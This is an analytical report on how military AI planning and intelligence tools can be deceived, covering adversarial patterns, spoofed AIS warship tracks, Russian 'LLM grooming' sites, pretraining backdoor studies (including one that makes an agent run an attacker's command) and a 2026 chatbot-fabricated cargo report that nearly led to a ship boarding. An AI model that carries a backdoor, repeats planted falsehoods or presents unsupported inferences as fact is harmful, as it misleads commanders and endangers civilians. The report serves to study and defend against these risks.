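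The StarCraft experiment does not show how much harm a single early falsehood would do, because the attacker altered the planner's information throughout the game. The planner also issued its orders directly, so no staff officer could ask why the tanks were heading into an empty sector.

Errors in staff work accumulate largely inside the plan, before anyone approves it. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe the sequence South Korean planners follow. The staff study the ground and the enemy's capabilities, predict what the enemy will do, draft courses of action in response, compare the drafts in a wargame and choose one. An error in the estimate of the enemy carries into the prediction and then into the manoeuvre plan. The wargame may not expose it, because it usually tests the drafts against the same predicted enemy.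 The resulting plan will be consistent, so a reviewing officer will have to question the initial estimate to find the error.

### Language models that draft plans

Newer planning tools use language models. Thunderforge, a Pentagon project with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril, is meant to take in operational data, draft plans and orders, and wargame the alternatives, initially for the US headquarters for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Park and colleagues note that there are few public evaluations of complete systems like this, because armies and their suppliers keep the details secret. Existing experiments test parts of the problem.

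In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models acted for opposing countries over many turns. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all since superseded, each selected civilian targets at least some of the time. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A measure of expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Part of that rise may reflect wars getting worse as they go on.

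No one attacked the models in Drinkall's simulations, so the results are a useful baseline. If two unaltered models differ almost fourfold in how often they propose striking civilian objects, an investigator who finds such a proposal in a draft plan cannot infer sabotage from it. The investigator would need to know how that model behaves on similar problems when nobody has interfered with it.

An outsider might also interfere through wording alone. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) describes a method that uses language models to rewrite text so that it keeps its meaning and reads naturally but leads another model to a wrong answer. Unlike prompt injection, this method adds no instruction that an alert reader could spot. The rewritten text also misled models that had played no part in producing it, which suggests that an attacker may not need a copy of the military's own model. But the experiments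 were on general language tasks, so they don't establish that a reworded intelligence report would change a brigade's plan.

### Access, distance and other sensors

The attacker in the StarCraft study had two large advantages, a complete copy of the planner and control of the link that fed it data. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues mentioned above, measured how much a copy helps an attacker. The accuracy of a small image classifier fell from 73 percent to 8 percent when the attacker knew everything about it. It fell to 18 percent when the attacker knew neither its design nor its training data and had to practise on a self-built substitute, so secrecy helped only a little. But this was a simple model of everyday pictures, and the attacker could alter every pixel.

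An attacker who wants to alter the pixels in a real headquarters must break into its network, and once inside has easier options. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories argue that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones once the attacker has access. Someone who can edit the commander's map can move a symbol on it without computing anything about the model. Smith and Ingram also point to the supply chain, where more actual incidents have been recorded. In early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public site from which developers download models. These contained conventional malware that can run on a developer's computer when they load the model.

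An enemy who stays outside the network has to change the physical scene, and the main obstacle is the camera's distance from it. Zhang and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it through scrub and desert, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In digital trials the patterns had cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep they confused the software at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. To work at the distances from which military aircraft observe, a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field, too large to use on a moving vehicle. A sharper camera would also resolve the patterns from farther away, however, so the 100-foot limit is specific to that camera and those prints.

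Changes in light, viewing angle and partial cover make the attacker's task harder still, because the attacker cannot choose when or from where the drone takes its images. They also make recognition harder for the defender. One of the three models in the Jeep trial often mistook the vehicle for a building even when it carried no pattern.

The other sensors gave mixed results. For radar, Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors on vehicles, and the software's accuracy score fell from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56 percent. For intercepted speech, a carefully computed disturbance reduced a program's accuracy in identifying the speaker from 82 to 70 percent, but plain static reduced it to 56 percent and a slight loss of recording quality reduced it to 32. An enemy would therefore have little reason to use the computed disturbance.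 The study tested ways of hiding a real object and left decoys for later work, a gap that matters for command error because a decoy drew Blue's fire at Zhurihe.

### Whether anyone can patch a learned model

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to find defences that would work against whole classes of deception. It considered existing defences too narrow because they protected models against particular, predefined attacks (DARPA, 2019). Meanwhile, according to DARPA's *GARD*, attackers needed less and less knowledge of a model, and their methods were holding up better against countermeasures.

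The programme's most visible product is a set of tools for testing defences. DARPA (2021) describes a testbed, Armory, where researchers can run a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. A defence that stops one pattern may fail if the pattern changes slightly. By 2024 the programme was due to wind down and had passed some of its defences to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024). A DARPA official called them state of the art, but a commander cannot tell from that comparison with other defences how often they fail.

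Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about repair. They argue that once a force has detected an attack, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial, and engineers can send out new software within hours. The radar result supports them. But an attack on a decision aid does its damage before people notice and counter it, and they estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks. They say noticing the attack can take anywhere from a short to a very long time, depending on luck and how often people make spot checks.

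A learned model is also harder to fix than hand-written rules. All its answers, including the mistakes, depend on the same millions of numbers, so retraining it against one pattern may leave it open to another and may break something that worked. Zhang and colleagues met this problem when they tried keeping spare models to replace any whose details an enemy had stolen, because they had to divide the training data among them. Under attack from an outsider, these weaker models were right only 10 to 12 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for a single model trained on all the data. Scrambling the input images made the attacks less effective but reduced the model's ordinary accuracy by 20 percent.

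Individual attacks are brittle, but the general weakness persists, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. In practice, a commander needs to know whether an enemy can prepare a new attack faster than the defender can notice the last one. Laboratory trials cannot establish this if the defender knows that an attack is under way.

DARPA started a second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), to test equipment under conditions closer to war. DARPA acknowledges that researchers usually test attacks in "relatively pristine" settings and that the risks to AI systems on a battlefield remain "largely unknown". SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and DARPA says the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to learn how an opponent could combine several kinds of attack to cause real harm. AFCEA's *DOD Agency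 Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes a programme still developing its tools and techniques. The 2025 notice to contractors, copied in GovernmentContracts.us' *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), specifies autonomous ground and air vehicles that forces could deploy within one to three years. SABER's findings may therefore be of limited use to a headquarters staff, whose planning software has people between its output and any action.

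In *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, Kunertova (2026) holds that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability, only more room for human error and miscalculation. This claim fits poorly with the experiments on patterns and noise, in which slight changes that a person would ignore disrupted the models, but it fits fairly well with the failure of those patterns outdoors.

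### Many sensors against many decoys

Combining several sensors should help the defender, since a printed pattern that confuses a camera does not affect a radar or a radio receiver. Zhang and colleagues recommend such data fusion but warn against relying on a simple majority vote among sensors. Their example is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car with cameras, radar and a laser scanner killed a woman walking her bicycle across the road. In the last 5.6 seconds, the software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding the record of her movement that would have shown her crossing the car's path. No one had deceived the car, but the case was unusual for all the sensors at once, and a vote would have returned the wrong answer. They advise keeping a continuous record of every object, whatever its current label.

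The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) examines the contest between hiding and finding more broadly and recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI in deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains the reasoning. AI will help the searching side by combining satellite images, radar and intercepted signals faster than analysts can. The hiding side can also use AI, in what the report calls "fog of war machines". These would direct large numbers of physical and electronic decoys, produce false radio traffic, move troops while no satellite is overhead, and occasionally reveal a real unit to add to the confusion.

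The argument rests partly on the fact that data fusion is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that solves every case quickly. If a staff has 40 reports and each could be real or false, there are more than a trillion possible combinations, and the software cannot judge the reports one at a time because they bear on one another. A faster computer helps only until the enemy adds a few more decoys.

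This proves less than it seems to, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers in the worst case. Programs routinely find good approximate answers to many NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes, and a commander only needs a picture of the vehicles that is good enough to act on. The report's other point, that no program can analyse information it does not have, is harder to dispute. If the real launcher is in a tunnel and emits nothing, better fusion of the reports about twenty dummies will not find it.

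The hiding side can also contaminate the evidence the searching side would use to learn to tell real from fake. An earlier War on the Rocks article on the same idea points out that software for detecting fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and that the hiding side can put signs of forgery into its own real radio traffic. The searching side's software may then dismiss the real traffic, and an analyst who has learned to distrust suspicious signals would make the same mistake.

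Additional sensors make deception harder but still possible. To fool a camera, a radar and a radio receiver at once, a decoy needs the right shape, the right radar reflection and a plausible transmitter, and someone has to move it as a real unit would move. These requirements rule out many simple decoys. However, a decoy that meets them will appear on the commander's map with three sensors in agreement, and the staff will trust it more than they would have trusted a single photograph.

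With enough cheap drones, the searching side might strike real launchers and dummies alike without needing to tell them apart. ScienceBlog reports that the RAND analysis predicts such drones will favour the larger force. But the searching side would still use up a weapon on each dummy, and if a launch revealed where it came from, the hiding side would gain a target.

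## False material planted in open sources

A false article or ship position costs much less than a physical decoy, which someone has to build and put where an enemy sensor will look. The opposing headquarters may also collect the false material unprompted. *The Data Is the Target*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, explains that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, so armed forces have a reason to combine their own satellite, radar and intelligence reports with commercial and open-source information. Public data also fill gaps. No navy can watch every merchant ship, but most large ships on international voyages have to broadcast their positions, and commercial suppliers sell the records. The PLA's purchasing requests show that it wants open-source data too.

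Militaries also depend on the public web when they use language models. The Pentagon gives its staff commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil, and developers train such models partly on public information, according to the trade site ExecutiveGov.

An attacker can get false information into a military system without a password by publishing it where the system will collect it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, contrasts this with a classic cyber attack, which usually requires access to a protected network, and with propaganda, which requires an audience. The user of a poisoned system may never see the original falsehood. The falsehood can enter through a live data feed, a web page that a language model looks up while answering a question, or text that developers used to train the model months earlier.

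### Invented warship tracks

On 4 and 5 February 2021, public tracking data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS) showed nine Swedish navy ships as if on manoeuvres south of Karlskrona. The navy told the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* that the positions were false. In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, the analyst Bjorn Bergman describes how an investigation with another nonprofit, SkyTruth, uncovered many more false tracks.

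The false tracks looked real on a map, but AIS messages carry much more than position, course and speed, and the analysts found a pattern in the other data that distinguished the false Swedish tracks. They searched a worldwide archive for it and found it in the tracks of nearly a hundred American and European naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021. Wired's *Phantom Warships Are Courting Chaos in Conflict Zones* (2021) put the total at more than 100 warships, from at least 14 European countries, Russia and the United States.

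The analysts then compared the tracks with free satellite images taken at the same time. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 radar satellites reliably detect ships longer than 50 metres, even through cloud. The radar image of the supposed position of the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship, showed two small Norwegian trawlers nearby but no survey ship. AIS showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships off Ireland, but a satellite photograph showed none of the six, and news reports and pictures placed them in ports elsewhere. As a control, the analysts checked the same vessels at times when their signals looked normal, and each time they found a ship in the right place. They confirmed false positions for 15 ships from seven countries. Many of the other tracks are still only suspect because no satellite image matched their place and time.

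Shore antennas had reported all the suspect positions, and satellites had reported none of them. An antenna in Gdynia, Poland, had apparently received a signal from a ship near Kiel, more than 300 miles away, although such antennas typically reach about 60 miles. This suggests that someone inserted fake messages into the data stream rather than transmitting them at sea, but antennas close to the supposed positions had reported other false tracks. Bergman does not know who created the false tracks or how they entered the data.

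Whoever faked the tracks chose sensitive places, making eleven warships from NATO and allied countries seem to enter Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or disputed waters around Crimea. On 18 and 19 June 2021 the British destroyer *Defender* seemed to sail from Odesa to a naval base in Russian-occupied Sevastopol, while a live webcam showed it docked in Odesa. Four days later the *Defender* did pass through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said its forces had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. Bergman points out that the destroyer was broadcasting its true position that day. If it had been silent, a false track could have shown it much closer to shore or manoeuvring in a threatening way.

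There is no evidence that any of these tracks misled a commander. But false ships had been in a widely used data feed for about five months before the Swedish case exposed them, and analysts needed a second sensor that the forger could not influence to confirm the deception. Sentinel-1 images a given part of Europe about every other day, which is too slow for an officer with twenty minutes to decide. One track placed the American destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russian waters so briefly that no image existed to check it. A navy has faster sensors of its own, but it relies on AIS most where those sensors are not providing coverage.

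### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites, unrelated to the Russian newspaper of that name. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only republishes content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites have few readers, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than a thousand visitors a day.

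This mismatch led the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, to suspect that the network's real purpose was to influence chatbots. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group's researchers call the practice "LLM (large language model) grooming". Leaked papers show that another Russian organisation, the Social Design Agency, had a similar aim. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg investigation, describes a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, along with monthly edits to "train" six AI platforms. The plan shows what the agency intended, but doesn't show that it succeeded.

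NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the falsehoods about a third of the time.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in a Harvard journal, disputes both this figure and the explanation. It criticises NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its scoring scheme, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. The study's own test, run from Manchester and Bern in April 2025, put 13 questions to four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 21 (5 percent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 percent) cited a Pravda site, but only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

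According to the study, these citations result from data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a topic finds mostly unreliable pages. By the study's reasoning, if grooming had worked, links to Pravda would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions, but almost all of them appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, for example about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia.

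The 416 answers came from asking the same 13 questions 32 times each, so they are a smaller sample than they seem. The study also does not show whether Pravda's text had entered any model's training data, because the chatbots could search the web as they answered. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) later found the network's content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and reported signs that models had learned from it. Data voids may therefore explain most of the citations, but training on Pravda's text could also have had some effect.

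The results of later tests varied widely, depending largely on the questions. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots coped well with 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories, although some of the AI summaries above search results did worse. The German broadcaster NDR found Pravda cited for only two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. A study by the British think tank Demos focused on a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. The study's co-author, Miller, reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6 percent of 3,000 answers from five models supported or amplified the outlet's claims.

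In October 2026, GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* deliberately tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids. Each model repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of its 128 answers, though many of these answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, or about a fifth of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48 percent, or about a third of all its answers.

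Members of the public rarely ask the kind of question that produces such results, but staff officers routinely ask about a single village, ship or missile battery, often before any journalist has written about it. An adversary can also create a data void by inventing an event. If it falsely reports that a town has been captured, a search will return only the false report, because no newspaper will have covered the capture.

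Planted pages of this kind can change a model's answers immediately, without altering the model. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding five malicious documents per question to the collection a model consulted produced the attacker's answer more than 90 percent of the time. A headquarters can delete such documents when it finds them, but text that a model has already learned from is much harder to remove.

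### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported how few documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns). The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens (pieces of words). The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

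The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers detected the gibberish using perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a noticeable breakdown. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1 percent. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used here. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training text, yet they worked as well as they did on the smallest model, which was trained on less than a twentieth as much clean text. More clean text therefore did not make the poisoned documents less effective, at least over this range.

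Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training. A staff officer would notice a summary that turned to nonsense, so this is closer to an availability attack than an integrity attack. In smaller experiments, a trigger made one model switch from English to German and made others comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language switch.

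Press accounts often overstate the result. ExecutiveGov applies it to a model "of any size", although the largest one tested had 13 billion parameters. Souly and colleagues placed the documents in the training data themselves, so they did not show that an outsider could do so. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. Training a model to react to a rare phrase is also different from training it to repeat a false claim as fact, so the study does not show that 250 false articles would make a model report that a brigade had moved.

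Later research has partly filled these gaps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's computer. The backdoor survived post-training on clean data and was stronger in larger models. At 4 billion parameters, the agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 93 percent of test prompts, compared with 52 percent at 1.7 billion and 13 percent at 0.6 billion. With another kind of trigger, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5 percent. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor. The main experiment used about 100 million poisoned tokens, some 240 times as many as the 250 documents contained, but the largest model still ran the command some of the time with about half a million.

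Getting text into the training data is difficult but possible. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated how public comments pass through the crawling and filtering that developers use. They estimated that 0.13 percent of web pages could carry a planted comment into a training set. At roughly that rate, an attacker would have to try to plant comments on about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the set, which the researchers consider feasible with automation.

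Graf and colleagues also found that such comments could make a model favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Post-training removed most of this bias, and removed more of it in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Model size therefore seems to have opposite effects on backdoors and planted opinions. One possible reason is that clean text seldom contradicts a rare trigger but contains plenty of other views about aircraft makers. If this pattern holds in the much larger commercial models, an adversary would find it easier to plant a backdoor than a general falsehood.

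Untargeted corruption is easier to detect. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that models became steadily worse at predicting clean text as the corrupted share of their training data rose, and that larger models were more sensitive to it. A developer who compares a new model with a clean one would see this decline, whereas Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

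### When two reports are really one

A planted falsehood does the most harm when it appears in separate reports that seem to confirm each other. As a hypothetical example, suppose a staff thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a cargo ship is carrying missile parts. A report then says that it is, and such a report is 20 times more likely if the suspicion is true than if it is false. The report raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 20 to 99, or about 17 percent. A second, independent report multiplies the odds by 20 again, to 400 to 99, or about 80 percent.

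If both reports come from the same planted source, the second adds no evidence. Someone who knows that the reports share a source, but not that the source is false, should still put the chance at 17 percent. The staff has come to treat a weak suspicion as a probable fact because it counted one report twice. Once it learns that the source was planted, it should return to about 1 percent.

Even a slight doubt that the two reports are independent can greatly lower the probability that the suspicion is true. Suppose each report would arrive 80 percent of the time if the suspicion were true and 4 percent of the time if it were false, which keeps the ratio at 20. If the staff sees a 10 percent chance that the reports share an origin, the probability falls from 80 percent to 55 percent. If it sees a 50 percent chance, the probability falls to 26 percent.

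In a real example from GDI's audit, Russian state-aligned sites claimed that Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says did not happen. Claude repeated the claim, but added that all the reports it had found came from Sputnik and TASS, which both cited the Russian Defence Ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. An officer reading this would know to count those reports as one source. Mistral, asked the same question eight times, sometimes found no evidence for the claim and sometimes presented the capture as fact.

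The Pravda network multiplies reports in the same way, because its sites copy from the same Russian outlets. Lawfare describes how AI systems can reinforce a story after it has spread through fringe websites. Ship-tracking companies also share data, so two of them may report the same false position from the same feed. Hershkovitz warns that analysts and models now draw on many of the same public references, including Wikipedia, so an analyst who checks a doubtful claim by hand may find the page that misled the model.

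### Provenance and source separation

Provenance records would let software group reports by origin before counting them. In 2025 guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommended checking provenance when data are collected, according to ExecutiveGov. Hershkovitz wants government agencies to require such checks from the time a dataset or model is created, because it may already contain false material by the time it is deployed.

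Some developers exclude known bad sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a European language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. GDI tested a similar list of 191 sites on Claude's web searches. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was 10 in one condition and 13 in the other, and the sample was too small to show a difference. A list can block only sites that someone has already identified, and copies of a claim may remain on other sites.

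A provenance record also shows where an item came from, but not whether it is true. A complete record for the phantom *Queen Elizabeth* might have traced the report to a genuine shore antenna. It would still have been useful, because it would have shown that only shore antennas, and no satellites, had reported the ship. Even this much is usually unavailable for a trained language model, because its answers carry no reliable link to the documents that shaped them.

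Source separation means keeping public and commercial data apart from data from a force's own sensors until someone has assessed both. A headquarters could run each important assessment twice, once with open sources and once without, and send the assessment to an analyst if the two conclusions differed. For the imaginary cargo ship, the second run would show that the assessment rested entirely on material that anyone could have published.

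Checking the origin of every public report would delay true warnings, many of which appear first in public sources. It is also a large task, because the 179 sources that fed Maven at Central Command in 2024 form 15,931 pairs, any of which might share a supplier. Agencies that hide a report's origin to protect an informant make the comparison harder. Hershkovitz adds that audits of trained models are expensive and can miss small, well-placed distortions, while attacks often cost little. Blake warns in *As the U.S. Military Integrates Artificial Intelligence, Data Integrity is Top Priority* that a force that can't verify its data will have to fall back on the slower methods that AI was supposed to replace.

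A headquarters therefore has to choose where to concentrate its checks. A wrong forecast of fuel demand will probably be noticed before it does much damage, so routine checks may be enough. An order to strike or board a ship is hard to take back, so an hour's delay to trace two reports to their origin is usually worthwhile.

### Civilian users of the same data

An attacker who poisons public data cannot limit the effect to the enemy's headquarters. According to Homeland Security Newswire, an operation meant only to fool a targeting system could also cause economic losses and harm civilians. Civilians may also be the target of decisions based on such data. In early 2026 the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system drew on open-source data and other material.

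Thousands of mariners rely on AIS to avoid collisions. The false warship tracks did not interfere directly with the signals ships exchange at sea, according to Bergman, but they could weaken sailors' trust in the system. Conservation groups also use AIS records to detect illegal fishing. Planted text can spread even more widely, because the commercial models that officers use also serve the public. A backdoor meant for a military planner could reach a hospital or a bank that uses the same model. Hershkovitz describes a 2018 medical study in which small, targeted changes to patient data misdirected a model for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots.

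Civilians also put false data into the sources that armed forces use, with no military purpose. Global Fishing Watch found that in February 2023, when the West was capping the price of Russian oil, four tankers broadcast elaborate false tracks in the western Black Sea while they were hundreds of miles away. Miller counts more than 50 companies that help clients get their material into AI answers. Before finding the phantom warships, Bergman's team had come across nonexistent sailing boats in the middle of the Atlantic. The organisers of a simulated race had fed the boats' positions into a public tracking site, which passed them on to other data providers.

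## The Chinese cargo ship nearly boarded in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, but stopped when officials discovered that an analyst had produced the report with an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CNN first reported the incident on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). There is no sign that an adversary contributed to the error, and an ordinary chatbot mistake is enough to explain it. But false information planted by an adversary could have reached commanders in the same way.

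### From the manifest to the aircraft

The analyst worked for US Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces. Its Pacific branch, in Hawaii, had supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, the analyst asked a chatbot to assess this intelligence. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and gave the wrong answer about the cargo. The analyst then had AI write up this answer as a standard intelligence report and circulated it to military officials.

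Commanders treated the report as accurate. A boarding party was preparing and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and halted the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its commercial voyage.

The retellings disagree about who gathered the material. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* says the chatbot drew on signals intelligence held by the government, while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst gave it the secret and public material. An analyst who chose the documents would at least have known which were public, but if the chatbot retrieved them, the analyst may never have seen the passage that led to the error.

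It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The distinction may matter little, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The Pentagon had promoted its GenAI.mil platform for research and for formatting documents, the two jobs the analyst gave to AI. But nobody has identified that platform as the tool involved, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to put their models on classified networks, partly to "streamline data synthesis", according to the *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. The incident may have happened before those models were added.

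### Anonymous sources and official silence

CNN did not name its sources for the story. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already airborne. Only one called the report "entirely false". Israel National News attributes the remark that it "almost started a war" to that same source, while The Indian Express attributes the remark to a different one.

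That remark is a judgement about what China would have done, and nobody can check it. The Maritime Executive is more cautious, saying that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident and could have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so outsiders cannot tell how wrong the chatbot was. It may have exaggerated the significance of some industrial equipment or invented the nuclear link. Some retellings go beyond the evidence. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* says the supposed components were going to Iran, but the news agency text in NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China* notes that CNN did not specify a destination.

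The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. On 21 September, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons called for an investigation. They asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to examine the episode. They also asked whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. Their letter, quoted at length in Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, refers to a "potential AI-hallucination" but relies on public reports, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account.

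The letter also states that Special Operations Command Pacific disseminated the false intelligence, whereas in press accounts the command supplied the original reporting on the manifest. An inspector general would need to settle this, because the headquarters that released the report was presumably responsible for reviewing it.

On 29 October, two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the near miss in a letter to President Trump about the use of chatbots. They asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*.

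### The checks that failed and the one that worked

The error began with the chatbot. A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a fluent answer whether or not the evidence supports it. Engineers call a false answer of this kind a hallucination. Hallucinations can be subtle. In a hypothetical case, a manifest lists vacuum pumps, which are used in both food factories and uranium enrichment plants. A chatbot might write that the pumps "could support enrichment", and a summary of that answer might then call them "nuclear components". Each change in wording is small, but the summary describes cargo that isn't on the manifest.

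The analyst had the first chance to catch the mistake, by comparing the chatbot's answer with the reporting on the manifest, but did not notice it. Several of CNN's sources said that analysts, especially younger ones, tend to trust these tools without enough scrutiny. This is older colleagues' impression, not a measurement. Automation bias also affects experienced people, and none of the accounts gives the analyst's age.

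A second reader could have caught the error before the report went out. The press accounts don't mention one, so either nobody reviewed the report or the reviewer missed the problem. The commanders who received it could also have asked what evidence supported the claim before they sent up aircraft. If anyone did ask, the answer did not stop the preparations.

The seizure of another ship that spring may also have made the claim seem plausible. According to Townhall (2026), US Marines seized the Iranian-flagged *Touska* in April, and the ship was reportedly carrying chemicals from China for making ballistic missiles. If the false report came later, its readers had just seen a seemingly similar case.

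Officials caught the false report simply by going back to the intelligence behind it, which did not support the claim. It is unclear whether a rule required this check or one person had a doubt. A rule would probably catch the next false report too, but an army cannot count on someone having a doubt in time. The check also came very late. If officials had made it an hour or two later, armed Americans might already have been aboard the Chinese ship.

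People made every decision in this sequence. An analyst sent the report, commanders ordered the preparations, and officials called them off. A human in the loop is supposed to prevent such errors, but one person familiar with current policy told CNN there was "no real guidance" on how that human would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire.

### What the standard format concealed

Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, describes an intelligence report in the usual format as the kind of document that military officials trust. That trust was reasonable because, until recently, someone who could write in that format had usually learned the work behind it, such as weighing sources and separating what a source reported from what an analyst inferred. The format was therefore indirect evidence that someone had done the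 work. A language model can produce the same headings and measured phrases in seconds without doing any of it, so the format is now weak evidence.

In this case it hid the fact that a chatbot had identified the cargo. Readers may also have been unable to tell which parts came from secret intercepts and which from public sources. This matters because an intercept can make the claims around it seem more credible. If the intercepts had established only where the ship was, and a web page had suggested what it carried, a report that blended the two could make the nuclear claim seem to come from American intercepts. Readers might then believe that two sources agreed about the cargo when there was only one weak source.

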